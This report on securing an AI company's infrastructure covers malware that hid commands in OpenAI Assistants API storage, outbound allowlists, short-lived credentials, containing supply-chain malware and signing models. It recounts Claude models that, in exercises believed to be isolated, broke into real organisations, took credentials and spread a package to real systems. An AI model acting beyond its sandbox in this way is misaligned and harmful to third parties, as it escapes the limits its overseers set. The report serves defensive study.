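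The attackers compressed and encrypted the commands, and SesameOp did the same with the results. Anyone without the keys would have seen only meaningless text in an ordinary customer's account.

OpenAI's review found that the SesameOp account had made only limited calls to the company's interface and had not used any model, so a filter that checks prompts for harmful requests would have had nothing to check. Attackers have also hidden control channels in ordinary cloud storage. *Plug. Play. Persist. Inside a Ready-to-Go Havoc C2 Infrastructure* (2025), a study of the publicly available attack toolkit Havoc, warns that attackers increasingly route the toolkit's traffic through Microsoft's cloud services and recommends watching for unusual traffic to SharePoint and OneDrive.

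Microsoft shared its findings with OpenAI, which disabled the key and the account. The attackers had used the interface's normal functions, so there was no flaw to repair. Disabling the account cut off this copy of the malware, but an attacker who still had another way in could install a copy with a different key.

OpenAI closed the Assistants API to everyone on 26 August 2026. OpenAI (2025) announced the date a year ahead and explained that the newer Responses API now had the same features. OpenAI had earlier aimed to close it in the first half of 2026, according to a statement quoted in the forum thread *Are they deprecating the Assistants API?*. SesameOp does not seem to have been the reason for the closure.

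The version of SesameOp that Microsoft found can no longer work. However, OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide* explains that programs using the new interface can create conversations, which OpenAI also stores on its servers. Attackers would have to rewrite the malware, but these conversations could probably carry their messages. Security researchers have since shown that chatbots able to open web pages can also relay messages between malware and an attacker's server.

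Some malware only imitates AI traffic. Akamai's *What We Do in the Shadow (AI)* describes a program that contacted its operators at a web path copied from OpenAI's chat interface, but on a server unrelated to OpenAI. Its requests lacked the access key, model name and list of messages that a genuine request contains. A company that allowed connections only to named AI providers would have stopped this program but not SesameOp.

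### One odd program among a thousand machines

Suppose Larkmoor rents a thousand machines for a month to reread old insurance claims. Each machine calls the same AI provider about 2,000 times a day, which makes about two million connections a day in total. One machine also has a backdoor that communicates through that provider, as SesameOp did.

The backdoor would make 1,440 connections a day if it retries every 60 seconds, or 96 if it checks every 15 minutes, which are about 0.07% and 0.005% of the total. The daily number of claims varies by far more than that, so neither figure would stand out.

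Counting each machine's connections helps only a little. The faster backdoor would raise its machine's total from 2,000 to 3,440, but a healthy machine with a batch of long claims might make 4,000. The slower one would add less than 5%.

Grouping the connections by program gives a much clearer result. Larkmoor's claims reader made two million connections from a thousand machines. A file-compression tool made only 96, all from one machine, and connected every day. A compression tool doesn't need to contact an AI provider, so even one connection would be worth investigating. Microsoft's report includes a search that lists each program that contacted OpenAI's interface, along with the number of connections, machines and days. The search requires monitoring software on every machine, because a firewall can normally identify only the machine that sent the traffic.

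Regular timing is another clue. *Temporal Analysis Framework for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2025) lists repetitive or persistent traffic as a possible sign of control through remote-access tools. But many legitimate programs also check in at fixed intervals, and attackers can vary theirs. SesameOp's operators could change its waiting time by posting a message. A reverse tunnel can make even fewer connections, since a working tunnel needs only one long connection. It retries every minute only when it cannot connect, so many connection attempts may mean that the channel is failing.

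Grouping by program fails when the malware runs inside a program that is supposed to call the AI provider. For example, anything the altered LiteLLM library sent to a provider would have appeared under the gateway's name. The makers of Yoba packaged a malicious library with genuine programs signed by OpenAI or Anthropic. The programs loaded the library when they started, so a log could show a real Claude or ChatGPT program with a valid signature.

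It can also fail when many programs run under the same name. CanisterWorm's backdoor was a Python script, so a log that recorded only "Python" would have grouped it with Larkmoor's claims reader if that was also written in Python. Recording each script's name would separate them.

### Restricting what can leave

An outbound allowlist blocks every outgoing connection except those to approved destinations. It works best on machines that need to reach few destinations. Larkmoor's gateway server, once installed, mainly has to reach three AI providers. If the list contained only those three, PoeLLM running on that server could not have read its poem, and CanisterWorm could not have reached its canister.

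Approving a domain usually approves everything the service offers, including storage. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) describes how SplitBench, a system for testing AI coding agents, avoids this weakness. Its agents cannot contact an AI provider directly. They send requests to a relay, which adds the provider's key and by default forwards only requests to run a model. The relay refuses requests to store objects in the provider's account.

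A relay like this would have stopped SesameOp, which needed both its own key and stored messages. Larkmoor's model gateway could serve as this relay if the firewall blocked every other machine from calling the providers directly. A channel like SesameOp's could then work only from the gateway, and attackers have already altered LiteLLM once.

AI developers reasonably object to allowlists because their work requires broad network access. They install unfamiliar packages, download models and datasets, and read documentation on sites nobody thought to approve. If the list is too short, developers will keep requesting exceptions, and some will look for ways around it.

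Teams that train AI agents have had to solve a similar problem, because their agents also need packages but should not have unrestricted internet access. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a proxy that checks the site, page and type of each request. It has ready-made rules for common sources such as PyPI, npm and the model-hosting site Hugging Face, and it blocks anything the rules do not allow. An audit mode records requests the proxy would normally block but lets them through, so the team can find missing rules before blocked requests interrupt anyone's work. The system in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) can redirect package requests to internal copies, and it logs requests separately for each sandbox, the closed environment in which an agent runs.

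Rules this detailed could have blocked the Nx uploads without blocking GitHub. Larkmoor could let laptops use the company's own repositories but refuse requests to create new ones elsewhere. However, the proxy has to decrypt traffic to apply such rules, which makes it worth attacking for all the passwords and access tokens that pass through it.

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how restrictions affected 12 AI coding agents on 89 tasks. The strictest setting combined a network allowlist with a mostly read-only disk and tight limits on privileges. Compared with no restrictions, it lowered success rates by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, depending on the agent, and raised costs by 16.0% to 167.3%. The restrictions made seven tasks impossible.

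These figures overstate how much an allowlist reduces success, because they include the effects of the other restrictions. The experiment had a middle setting that removed administrator rights but left the network open. The success rate of the model GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 71.9% to 56.6% in the middle setting and to 53.9% in the strictest. Grok 4.5's success rate fell from 82.0% to 73.0%, then rose to 74.9%, but its costs increased by about half between the middle and strictest settings. So the allowlist probably caused little of the drop in success for these two agents, but it may have made the work more expensive. The restrictions might hinder human developers less, since they can ask for an exception, whereas nobody told the agents about the restrictions.

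Per-program rules allow only named programs to connect to a given destination. Larkmoor could let the claims reader call the AI provider but block the compression tool from doing so. These rules stop connections that the search by program would only find, but malware inside an approved program can still connect. They are also hard to maintain on engineers' laptops, where new programs appear every week and several may have good reason to call an AI provider.

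Behavioural alerts do not block anything in advance, but they can catch activity that no rule anticipated. They work only once the malware does something unusual, which may take a while. Black Lotus Labs first noticed PoeLLM when an infected machine contacted a control server and soon began scanning the internet for other victims. Nobody detected SesameOp from its traffic in the months before Microsoft's team arrived. The team found it by looking for unusual libraries on the machines themselves.

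## Access control and stolen credentials

Access control determines whether a system carries out a request or refuses it. It applies earlier than rules about outgoing traffic, which limit an intruder who is already inside. It requires establishing who sent the request, what they may do and how long that permission lasts. Many systems, including Larkmoor's, handle only one or two of these well.

The support console has strict identity checks, but once logged in, either of the two IT staff can run any command on every laptop, and the browser session stays open all day. A thief who copied the session cookie at ten in the morning could do the same until the evening.

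The Ray cluster does worse on all three questions, because everyone holds the same token, with full rights and no expiry date.

The build pipeline has the best access controls. It uses short-lived identity tokens, and its test job can only read the source code. But the stored token for publishing Larkmoor's customer package works until someone revokes it.

### Logins, machine identities and approved tools

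The standard advice on remote administration software is the *Guide to Securing Remote Access Software*, which the US agencies CISA and the NSA published with partners in June 2023. It mainly recommends strong authentication, least privilege, network segmentation and control over which remote tools may run. CISA's *JCDC Remote Monitoring & Management Cyber Defense Plan* (2023) describes the wider effort to which the guide belongs.

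None of this was new in 2023, but few small organisations were doing it. CISA cites a 2021 survey in which only 13% of small and medium-sized operators of critical infrastructure knew of its guidance or followed it.

Authentication has to cover every management interface, meaning every page or port through which someone can control a system. A company usually secures the console's login page but overlooks the plug-in, the test dashboard or the job interface. The blank access key in RMM+ was one such failure.

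AI agents now find such openings without help. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three real organisations during security exercises that it and its testing partner Irregular believed were cut off from the internet. In the most serious case, described in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026), the exercise's fictional target shared its name with a real internet domain. Claude Opus 4.7 failed to reach the fictional company, found the real one and got in through weak passwords and interfaces that required no login. It took credentials and opened a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic had little reason to exaggerate such an embarrassing incident, so its account is good evidence that interfaces without logins still let attackers in.

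A login that requires a code is still vulnerable to phishing, because a fake login page can ask for the code and pass it straight to the real site. Phishing-resistant login uses a cryptographic key stored on a small hardware device or in the laptop itself. The real site sends a random challenge, and the key signs it. The signature covers the address of the site the browser is visiting, so a signature made for the fake address doesn't work at the real one. The main advantage is that the user doesn't have to notice that the site is fake. But this method protects only the login. An attacker can still steal the session cookie created afterward, so the console should also end idle sessions and require the key again before a risky command.

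If each of Larkmoor's training machines had its own credential, the company could cancel one without disturbing the rest, and its logs would show which machine had made a request. With short-lived credentials, a job proves its identity to a token service, which issues a credential that covers one task and expires within minutes. If the job is still running, it requests another, so nobody has to store a long-lived password where a thief might find it.

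The natural way to control remote-support tools is to list the ones that staff may run and raise an alert whenever any other appears. An alert for a product Larkmoor has never bought is easy to interpret. But a list that approves ScreenConnect by name or signature would also approve a rogue ScreenConnect client. The list has to specify the relay or account that the client connects to, which takes more work to set up and may need changing when the vendor moves its servers.

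### Approval by a second person

Some actions are dangerous even when an authorised person requests them. A system can hold such requests until a second authorised person confirms them. An attacker with one stolen session would then have to steal an approver's session too, or deceive an approver, who can ask what the command is for.

The 2023 guide recommends an approval process for scripts and a safeguard against mass commands. It gives the example of requiring proof of identity again when an account tries to send commands to ten or more devices within an hour. The RMM+ attack shows that this limit is hard to set. Huntress's count averages six machines per organisation, so a limit of ten might never have triggered in many of them. A limit that counted every machine managed through one MSP's console would have been more likely to trigger. The check would also have to run where ScreenConnect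 sends out commands, because the attackers never went through its login page.

Second-person approval is also one of the few controls that work against insiders, who have genuine logins and permissions. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic warns in the filing that outsiders might get hired under a false identity to reach its secrets, or that someone might pressure real employees.

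An approval rule offers little protection if an attacker can get around the system that enforces it. GitHub's environment protection rules let a project hold a deployment until a named reviewer approves it. SafeDep's *Inside the Miasma Software Supply Chain Attack Toolkit* reports that Miasma, a set of criminal tools for altering packages, can bypass those rules and start deployments. SafeDep sells protection against such attacks, but any team, including Larkmoor, should still check whether the account that requests a release can also edit, skip or switch off the rule. If it can, an attacker needs only one stolen token to release software without approval.

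### Isolating what matters most

Network isolation prevents outsiders and most insiders from connecting to a system. It is the best protection for software with a weak login, because an attacker has to get onto the right network before trying to log in.

Network isolation can also fail without anyone noticing. In Anthropic's exercises, Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the machines online. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed until extra monitoring caught the mistake. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 test runs to find the three incidents. A team that relies on a closed network should therefore regularly try to connect out from inside it and in from outside.

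Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consulting firm Accenture, told CRN that such tests now need a true air gap, meaning no network connection. CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* reports that Anthropic promised closer monitoring and stronger containment but did not commit to an air gap. Requiring one is reasonable for a test of hacking skills but would be impractical for most of Larkmoor's work, which depends on downloaded packages and rented machines.

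In *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (April 2024), the NSA, CISA and agencies from four other countries advise operators to isolate the storage that holds model weights and to harden every interface that can read it. Larkmoor does neither, since any job on its Ray cluster can read the finished weights.

The largest developers have published some of their own security rules. In spring 2025 Anthropic said it would add protections before releasing any model that tests showed could help a moderately resourced state programme develop chemical or biological weapons, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. By then it had also committed to sweeping its offices for hidden surveillance devices. When it put the stricter protections into force that May, it described requiring two people to approve access to model weights, limiting staff computers to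 a list of allowed programs, and setting early limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because weights are large files, slowing their transfer gives the company time to notice a theft. These are the company's own descriptions, so they are better evidence of what it thinks is necessary than of how well the measures work.

### A shared token and a 15-minute credential

Suppose a thief copies a credential from a Larkmoor engineer's laptop at 9:00 and the company notices at noon. The thief can download 100 megabytes a second, and the finished weights take up 140 gigabytes. The table compares Ray's shared token with a credential that expires after 15 minutes and gives read access to only one folder of test claims.

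| | Shared token without expiry | 15-minute credential for one task |
|---|---|---|
| Time the thief can use it | Three hours, plus the time Larkmoor needs to replace it | 15 minutes at most |
| Most data the thief could download by noon | 1,080 GB | 90 GB |
| What the thief can reach | Training data, weights and every machine in the cluster | One folder of test claims |
| Larkmoor's work at noon | Restart the cluster and give everyone a new token | Check what the thief read |

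The shorter lifetime cuts the thief's time by at least eleven-twelfths, but the limit to one task matters more because it stops the thief from opening the weights at all, whatever the connection speed. The weights take 23 minutes and 20 seconds to download. A thief with the shared token would finish before 9:24, so noticing the theft after one hour instead of three would not have saved the weights. If the 15-minute credential could also read the weights, the thief would get about two-thirds of the file before the credential expired. On a connection twice as fast, the thief would get the whole file in less than 12 minutes.

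A thief can also use a 15-minute credential to create something that lasts longer, such as a new access key or a scheduled job, and so keep access after the credential expires. The task's permissions therefore have to exclude creating credentials and starting other jobs.

The comparison applies to a thief who copies one credential and leaves. Malware that is still running inside the authorised job can use a credential as soon as the job receives it and take the next one when the job renews. It would collect twelve credentials over three hours. Akamai found that the malware in the May 2026 attack on npm packages took tokens from a running build job and immediately exchanged them for the right to publish, so expiry did not stop the attack.

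Least privilege still helps in that situation, since the malware can do only what the job can do. Another Claude incident shows what happens without it. Claude Mythos 5 published a Python package on PyPI to attack a fictional company, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour. One belonged to a security company whose scanner installs new packages to examine them. According to Help Net Security, Claude collected credentials from that scanner and used them to enter more of the company's infrastructure. A machine that runs untrusted code should not hold credentials for other systems.

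### Cathedral's intrusion at Anthropic

In October 2026 it became public that a startup called Cathedral had entered Anthropic's business systems through other companies' software. Former staff of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office, founded Cathedral to apply AI to American military cyber operations, according to the OECD's *AI Military Cyber Startup Cathedral Launched with $1.4 Billion Valuation* (2026). Cathedral reported its findings through Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws.

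Cathedral's researchers first spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software and failed. They then targeted the third-party programs that Anthropic uses for sales and administration, and their AI agents gained access within 12 hours. Inc. Russia, citing the Washington Post, reports that the agents reached meeting transcripts, data on salaries and job offers, and Slack messages about the company's most advanced models.

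Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said Cathedral had not reached source code, model weights, customers' messages or the models' replies. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* quotes Anthropic's statement that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it ended the access the same day. Anthropic found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws. It kept the affected services off until their vendors confirmed repairs.

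Anthropic says that Cathedral overstated the risk to national security and broke the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did inside. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, as is normal in the industry. Both companies have a commercial interest in their accounts. Cathedral sells cybersecurity services and has contracts with three federal agencies, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

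Their accounts of what the agents reached are fairly consistent and offer some support for separating systems. An intruder got into the business side but did not reach the weights or source code. The support is limited because Cathedral says it held back. It may have stopped before it reached a barrier, so the case can't show how strong the barrier was.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs concluded that "security maturity is capped by the weakest vendor you integrate with". That is true of the systems a vendor's software connects to, but too strong for a whole company, which can keep its other systems separate. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, studied Cathedral's findings and called them serious. He thought Anthropic could have handled its outside software suppliers better.

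Separation kept the intruder away from the model files, but employees had discussed the models in Slack, on the business side. RBC-Ukraine's *Пробили защиту за 12 часов* reports that an Anthropic developer had resigned publicly in September, objecting to the use of ordinary messaging programs such as Slack for critical work. A company can put its weights on a closed network fairly easily, but it is much harder to keep its researchers' conversations there.

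An outsider can benefit from a restricted model without stealing its weights. Unauthorised people gained access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos with the help of information from a breach at Mercor, a company that handles data for AI developers. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the Mercor breach to the attack on LiteLLM. Keeping the weights on a separate network does not prevent this kind of access, because the model's interface has to accept connections from customers, so the interface needs its own check on who is connecting.

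### Containing a compromise

In May 2026, attackers set a trap for teams that followed the instinct to revoke stolen tokens as soon as they found malware on a machine. The malware, known as Mini Shai-Hulud, spread through altered npm packages, including those of TanStack, a popular set of tools for building web applications.

According to SANS, the malware set the trap by saving the stolen GitHub token on the victim's machine, together with a command that the attackers supplied. A background service then tried the token on GitHub every 60 seconds. Once GitHub refused it, the service ran the command, deleted its own traces and stopped. If nobody revoked the token, the service shut down after 24 hours. The service was named "GitHub Token Validity Monitor", which sounds like something a developer might have installed on purpose.

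Akamai and the software company Infinum both report that the command erased the user's home directory, which holds a person's own files. Infinum's report, *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine*, is an account of its own response. The two analyses are good evidence of what the code would do, but not of how many people lost files. SafeDep found a similar trap in Miasma, so defenders should expect to see others.

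The safe order is to isolate the machine first, which stops the attackers from sending new commands, and then search for persistence mechanisms. Snyk's *Removing Malware with GitHub Token Deadman Switch* (2026) recommends disabling the monitoring service before replacing credentials. BeyondMachines' *TanStack npm Packages Compromised in "Mini Shai-Hulud" Supply Chain Attack* reports that the malware also left hooks in the settings folders of Claude Code and Visual Studio Code, so someone who removed only the service could restart the malware by opening a project.

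With this order, a stolen token keeps working while the team searches, and that delay could do more harm than the trap. In the Nx attack, thieves used stolen tokens to expose thousands of private repositories, whereas an engineer who regularly sends code to GitHub might lose only a day's work and some personal files to the trap. Delay is even riskier with Miasma, which publishes its victims' tokens where later copies of the malware can find and use them.

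Disconnecting the laptop from the network first removes most of the conflict between revoking the token and protecting the files. According to SANS, the service acts when GitHub refuses a request, and a disconnected machine receives no reply. Larkmoor could disconnect the laptop, revoke the token from another computer minutes later and then search the laptop. It would have to disarm the service before reconnecting, and another version of the malware might also treat a lost connection as a trigger. If nobody could reach the laptop, for example because its owner was on a flight, Larkmoor should revoke the token anyway and accept the risk to the files, because waiting out the 24 hours would give the thief a full day to use the token.

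Replacing credentials takes longer than most teams expect, because they have to replace the credentials for everything the infected machine could reach. ThaiCERT reports that the May malware searched more than 100 places for credentials. After the Claude Code attack, Cursor advised replacing sessions as well as passwords and keys, and doing so from a trusted system, according to Help Net Security. Attackers may capture a new password if it is typed on the infected machine.

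Malware from the TanStack supply-chain attack in May infected two OpenAI employees' devices. The attackers used stolen credentials to enter some internal source-code repositories and took a small amount of credential material. OpenAI isolated the affected systems, ended sessions, replaced credentials and restricted parts of its deployment process, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI responds to TanStack supply chain cyber attack*. The exposed material included information about the certificates that identify OpenAI's applications as genuine. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports no evidence that the attackers reached user data or production systems, or altered OpenAI's software. The company still replaced the certificates and asked all users of its Mac applications to update them by 12 June.

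The last step is to rebuild the machine from a clean copy, which also removes any persistence mechanisms that a search missed because nobody knew to look for them. The rebuild works only if the team doesn't restore the infected settings folders along with the engineer's files.

### The cost to research

Researchers reasonably object that these controls slow them down. Least privilege causes the most trouble, because someone exploring an idea often can't say in advance which data or machines they will need. For two of the AI coding agents that Davidovich and colleagues tested, losing administrator rights lowered success rates more than the network limits did. Researchers can request exceptions, but that also takes time.

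The other measures differ in how much work they add for researchers. Touching a hardware key takes a second and replaces typing a code. Short-lived credentials add almost no work if the software renews them automatically, but a training run that lasts for days then depends on the token service staying up. Larkmoor would have to make sure that a brief failure of that service paused the run instead of ending it.

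Approval by a second person is deliberately slow. If Larkmoor required it for every training job, the approvers would soon confirm requests without reading them, and the process would delay work without protecting the company. It makes more sense to give researchers wide freedom on a cluster that holds only test data, and to require approval only for a few rare actions, such as copying the weights, releasing the customer package or sending one command to every laptop.

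Even a short list causes trouble in a small company. Larkmoor has two people in IT, so when one is on holiday, nobody can approve the other's commands. Larkmoor would need a third approver from outside IT who understands the commands well enough to refuse one.

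## What a signature proves

Access control determines who may release Larkmoor's customer package, but a customer who downloads the package can't see who logged in at Larkmoor. With code signing, Larkmoor attaches a cryptographic signature to the file, and the customer's computer uses it to confirm that the file was signed with Larkmoor's key and hasn't changed since.

### Signing a one-line file

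Signing uses a pair of linked keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to everyone. The signer's software runs the file through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short number called a hash. It then combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. The customer's computer hashes the file it received and uses the public key to check that the signature matches that hash. It also checks the signer's certificate, in which a certificate authority confirms whose public key it is. If the private key leaks, the authority can revoke the certificate, and the file should then fail the check even though its signature still matches the hash.

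Suppose Larkmoor's package contains a settings file that holds only the number 1030, the largest claim in dollars that a customer's system may pay without asking a person. A toy hash that adds up the digits gives 4. Larkmoor's private key is 7. To sign, its software raises the hash to the seventh power, which gives 16,384, then divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature.

The public key is 3. The customer's computer raises 16 to the third power, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, the same as the file's hash, so the file passes.

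| What the attacker does | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| Changes 1030 to 5030 after Larkmoor signs | Fails, because the file's hash is now 8 and the signature still gives 4 |
| Changes 1030 to 5030 before Larkmoor signs | Passes, because Larkmoor signs the hash 8 and the new signature, 2, gives 8 |
| Changes the file and signs it with a stolen copy of Larkmoor's key | Passes until the authority revokes the certificate |
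| Changes the file and signs it with another key | Fails only if the customer's software insists on Larkmoor's key |
| Supplies last year's signed file, which had a higher limit | Passes, because the old signature is still valid |
| Changes a different file that Larkmoor never signed | Passes, because the check does not cover that file |

The toy example differs from real signing in two ways. Its hash is the sum of the digits, so an attacker could change 1030 to 3010 without changing the hash, but nobody has found two different files with the same hash under the common hash function SHA-256. Anyone could also work out the private key from a number as small as 33, so real systems that use this method need numbers hundreds of digits long.

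A valid signature proves that these exact bytes were signed with a particular key, but not that the bytes are safe or that the key's owner meant to approve them.

### Tampered source and a genuine listing

If an attacker tampers with the source before a company builds and signs an update, the signature check still passes, as in the table's second row. This happened at SolarWinds. The intruders did not need the signing key because the company signed their code for them, although CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, cites SolarWinds as a case of a leaked key. Locking the key in a hardware device would not have helped. SolarWinds needed to protect the source and the build, or compare the release with a copy built elsewhere.

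The attackers changed the Claude Code extension distributed through Cursor's marketplace after Anthropic had finished with it. An editor that required a signature from Anthropic's own key would have rejected the altered file. A signature from the marketplace would be weaker protection, because an intruder inside the marketplace might be able to get an altered file signed.

The editor would also need a trustworthy copy of Anthropic's public key. If the marketplace supplied the key along with the extension, an intruder could replace both. Anthropic's name on the listing offered no protection against a replaced file, because nothing tied the name to the file's contents.

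### The Axios attack and OpenAI's first replacement

Axios is a JavaScript library for making web requests, and its main version line has more than 100 million downloads a week. According to the lead maintainer, whose account is quoted in *Re* (Solar Designer, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, the attack began about two weeks before 31 March 2026. Someone posing as a company's founder invited the maintainer to a convincing Slack workspace and then to a Microsoft Teams meeting. During the meeting, a message claimed that something on the maintainer's computer was out of date. The maintainer installed the supposed update, which gave the attackers control of the computer and access to the npm account.

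The attackers published an altered version of Axios, 1.14.1, at 00:21 UTC on 31 March and another, 0.30.4, about 40 minutes later. Both versions brought in a second package that installed a backdoor. When users reported the problem on GitHub, the attackers used the maintainer's account to delete the reports. npm removed both versions at 03:15. Google's *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) attributes the attack to UNC1069, a financially motivated group linked to North Korea.

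Trend Micro reports that every genuine Axios 1.x release had come from the project's build pipeline, which authenticated to npm with an identity token. The attackers published by hand with a stolen access token. Because npm still accepted this older method, the pipeline's safer one offered little protection. Techzine reports that the project has since begun removing long-lived npm credentials.

One of the build jobs that downloaded version 1.14.1 belonged to OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), the job was part of the process for signing the company's Mac applications, including ChatGPT Desktop, Codex and Atlas, and had access to the signing certificate. The certificate itself is public, so the danger was that the private key that goes with it could have been stolen.

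OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not taken the certificate, partly because of when the malware ran and when the job received the certificate. The company replaced it anyway. It found no evidence that the attackers had accessed user data, compromised its systems or altered its software, and it said passwords and API keys were unaffected.

An attacker with the key could have signed a malicious program so that it appeared to come from OpenAI. But macOS also checks for notarization, a record that Apple has scanned the program. OpenAI worked with Apple to prevent new notarizations under the old certificate, so macOS would block a newly signed fake by default. A user could still override the warning, and victims of fake updates have approved similar prompts.

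Revoking the certificate would have closed that gap, but it would also have blocked new downloads and first launches of OpenAI's older applications, because the certificate alone doesn't show whether OpenAI or a thief signed a program. OpenAI announced the problem on 10 April and set the revocation for 8 May to give users time to update. It promised to revoke the certificate sooner if it saw any misuse.

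The delay was reasonable given how little evidence of theft OpenAI had. The company reviewed every notarization under the old certificate and found nothing unexpected, which is good evidence that nobody had passed a fake through Apple's scan. The review would not have revealed a program that a thief had signed but never submitted to Apple.

Replacing a certificate also affects companies that allow only approved programs. According to its help page, OpenAI's team identifier has stayed the same but the certificate's fingerprint has changed. Because the identifier stays the same, a rule based on it keeps working after a replacement but may also accept a program signed with the stolen key. A rule based on the fingerprint is stricter, but an administrator has to update it each time.

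### The second replacement, five weeks later

On 13 May, five days after the first revocation date, OpenAI announced that it would replace its certificates again because the TanStack attackers had entered repositories containing signing certificates. This time the attack exposed OpenAI's keys for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android, although only Mac users had to update their applications themselves.

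OpenAI did not say whether the credentials the attackers took from those repositories included the signing keys, but it said they took no other information or code. It found no malicious software signed with its certificates and no misuse of the stolen credentials. OpenAI made these findings itself, with help from an outside forensics firm it did not name.

OpenAI again blocked new notarizations and delayed revoking the certificate until 12 June, the deadline for users to update. Its Mac users therefore had to update for two certificate changes in about five weeks.

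The affected systems in both incidents lacked a minimum age for new packages, a cooldown that PyPI recommends. OpenAI blamed the first incident on a workflow that lacked this setting and that requested an outside action by a movable tag instead of an exact version. A one-day minimum would have kept out the altered Axios. OpenAI then began adding the setting across the company, but the two devices infected in the second incident had not yet received it. OpenAI said the updated configuration would have prevented the download.

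### Signing without a stored key

OpenAI had to replace its certificates because intruders might have copied private keys that would remain useful for a long time. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, reduces this risk by using a new key for each signature, and only for a few moments. Sigstore calls this "keyless" signing.

If Larkmoor signed its customer package this way, the release job would create a key pair in memory and send its GitHub identity token to Sigstore's certificate authority. The authority would check the token and issue a certificate that ties the public key to Larkmoor's release workflow. The certificate would be valid for 10 minutes, according to Sigstore's *Fulcio*. The job would sign the package and destroy the private key. Sigstore would then record the package's hash, the signature, the public key and the time of signing in a public log.

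A customer can check the signature months later, because the log shows that Larkmoor made it while the certificate was valid. The customer also has to check that the signing identity belongs to Larkmoor's workflow, because anyone with a Google, Microsoft or GitHub account can get a valid Sigstore signature under their own name.

An intruder who copied Larkmoor's repositories would find no signing key in them. But malware running inside the release job, as the altered Axios did at OpenAI, could use the job's identity token to sign a file of its own. The customer's check would accept that file. The log would contain an entry that Larkmoor did not expect, but this would help only if someone was monitoring the log, which Sigstore's *Security model* makes a condition of long-term trust. Revoking the certificate would achieve nothing because it would already have expired, so Larkmoor would have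 to tell customers to reject that particular file.

Sigstore would not have spared OpenAI's Mac users their updates either, because macOS expects a certificate issued through Apple.

### How to sign a model

A large model may consist of dozens of files. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a common format for signing them together. In *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain that one signature can cover the weights, configuration files, datasets and tokenizer (which splits text into pieces for the model). The signer can use Sigstore or an ordinary key.

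The signing program hashes each file and lists the file names with their hashes. It signs the list and stores the result in a separate file, so the model stays unchanged. To verify the model, a user's computer checks the signature on the list, hashes the files again and compares the new hashes with the listed ones. If someone changes one weight in Larkmoor's model, the hash of the file that contains it no longer matches the list.

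Hashing the files separately lets a computer work on several at once and lets a user check only the files they need. For extremely large files, CoSAI suggests hashing portions separately too.

The check need not take long. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) reports the time needed to hash 140 GB of test data, the size of Larkmoor's weights. The download took 37 minutes. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1% to that time, while hashing it afterwards added about 20 minutes because the computer had to read everything from disk again. These figures come from one test machine and exclude the time needed to check the signature itself, which does not depend on the model's size.

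NVIDIA is the clearest large user of the format. Since March 2025 it has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. By 2026 it was also using the format for agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts for AI agents. IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore, but IBM's *Signature verification* calls the feature experimental. Google tested automatic signing on its model-sharing site Kaggle, and OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes that signing as a prototype.

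Users often have to check these signatures themselves. NVIDIA's model-serving software automatically compares downloaded files with expected checksums, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes the signature check as a separate procedure. Kliukovkin has proposed an automatic check for KServe, a platform for serving models on Kubernetes. In its strict setting, a server would refuse to start if the signature was wrong or missing. If the server accepted models without signatures, an attacker who controlled the storage could delete the signature to avoid the check.

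The proposed check would also compare the model's name and, where possible, its version with what the operator expected. Without that comparison, an attacker could substitute an older model that the same company had signed, perhaps one with a known fault.

### What the signature leaves out

Signing only a model's weights leaves the templates and settings around it unprotected. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that alters them and reports that developers often leave them unsigned. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs would prevent that attack.

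Many people also run a file other than the one the developer signed. To fit a model on an ordinary computer, someone converts its weights to less precise numbers, a step called quantization. The developer's signature does not cover the converted file. Whoever converted it can sign it, but their signature would be just as valid if they had also tampered with the model.

An independent party could catch the alteration by repeating the conversion and comparing the files, if the converter had published enough information. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded collections of such files on Hugging Face. None recorded everything their test required, mainly because the file format has no place to record the machine and software used for the conversion. When they supplied two missing settings, they exactly reproduced seven of eight files from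 four collections. This suggests that the problem is mostly missing records, which converters could fix.

Even if every file is signed, the signatures do not show how the developer trained the model. Training on poisoned data (examples altered to teach a model bad behaviour) produces a file of weights that can be signed like any other. Google's (2025) promise that users can trust a signed model therefore assumes that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

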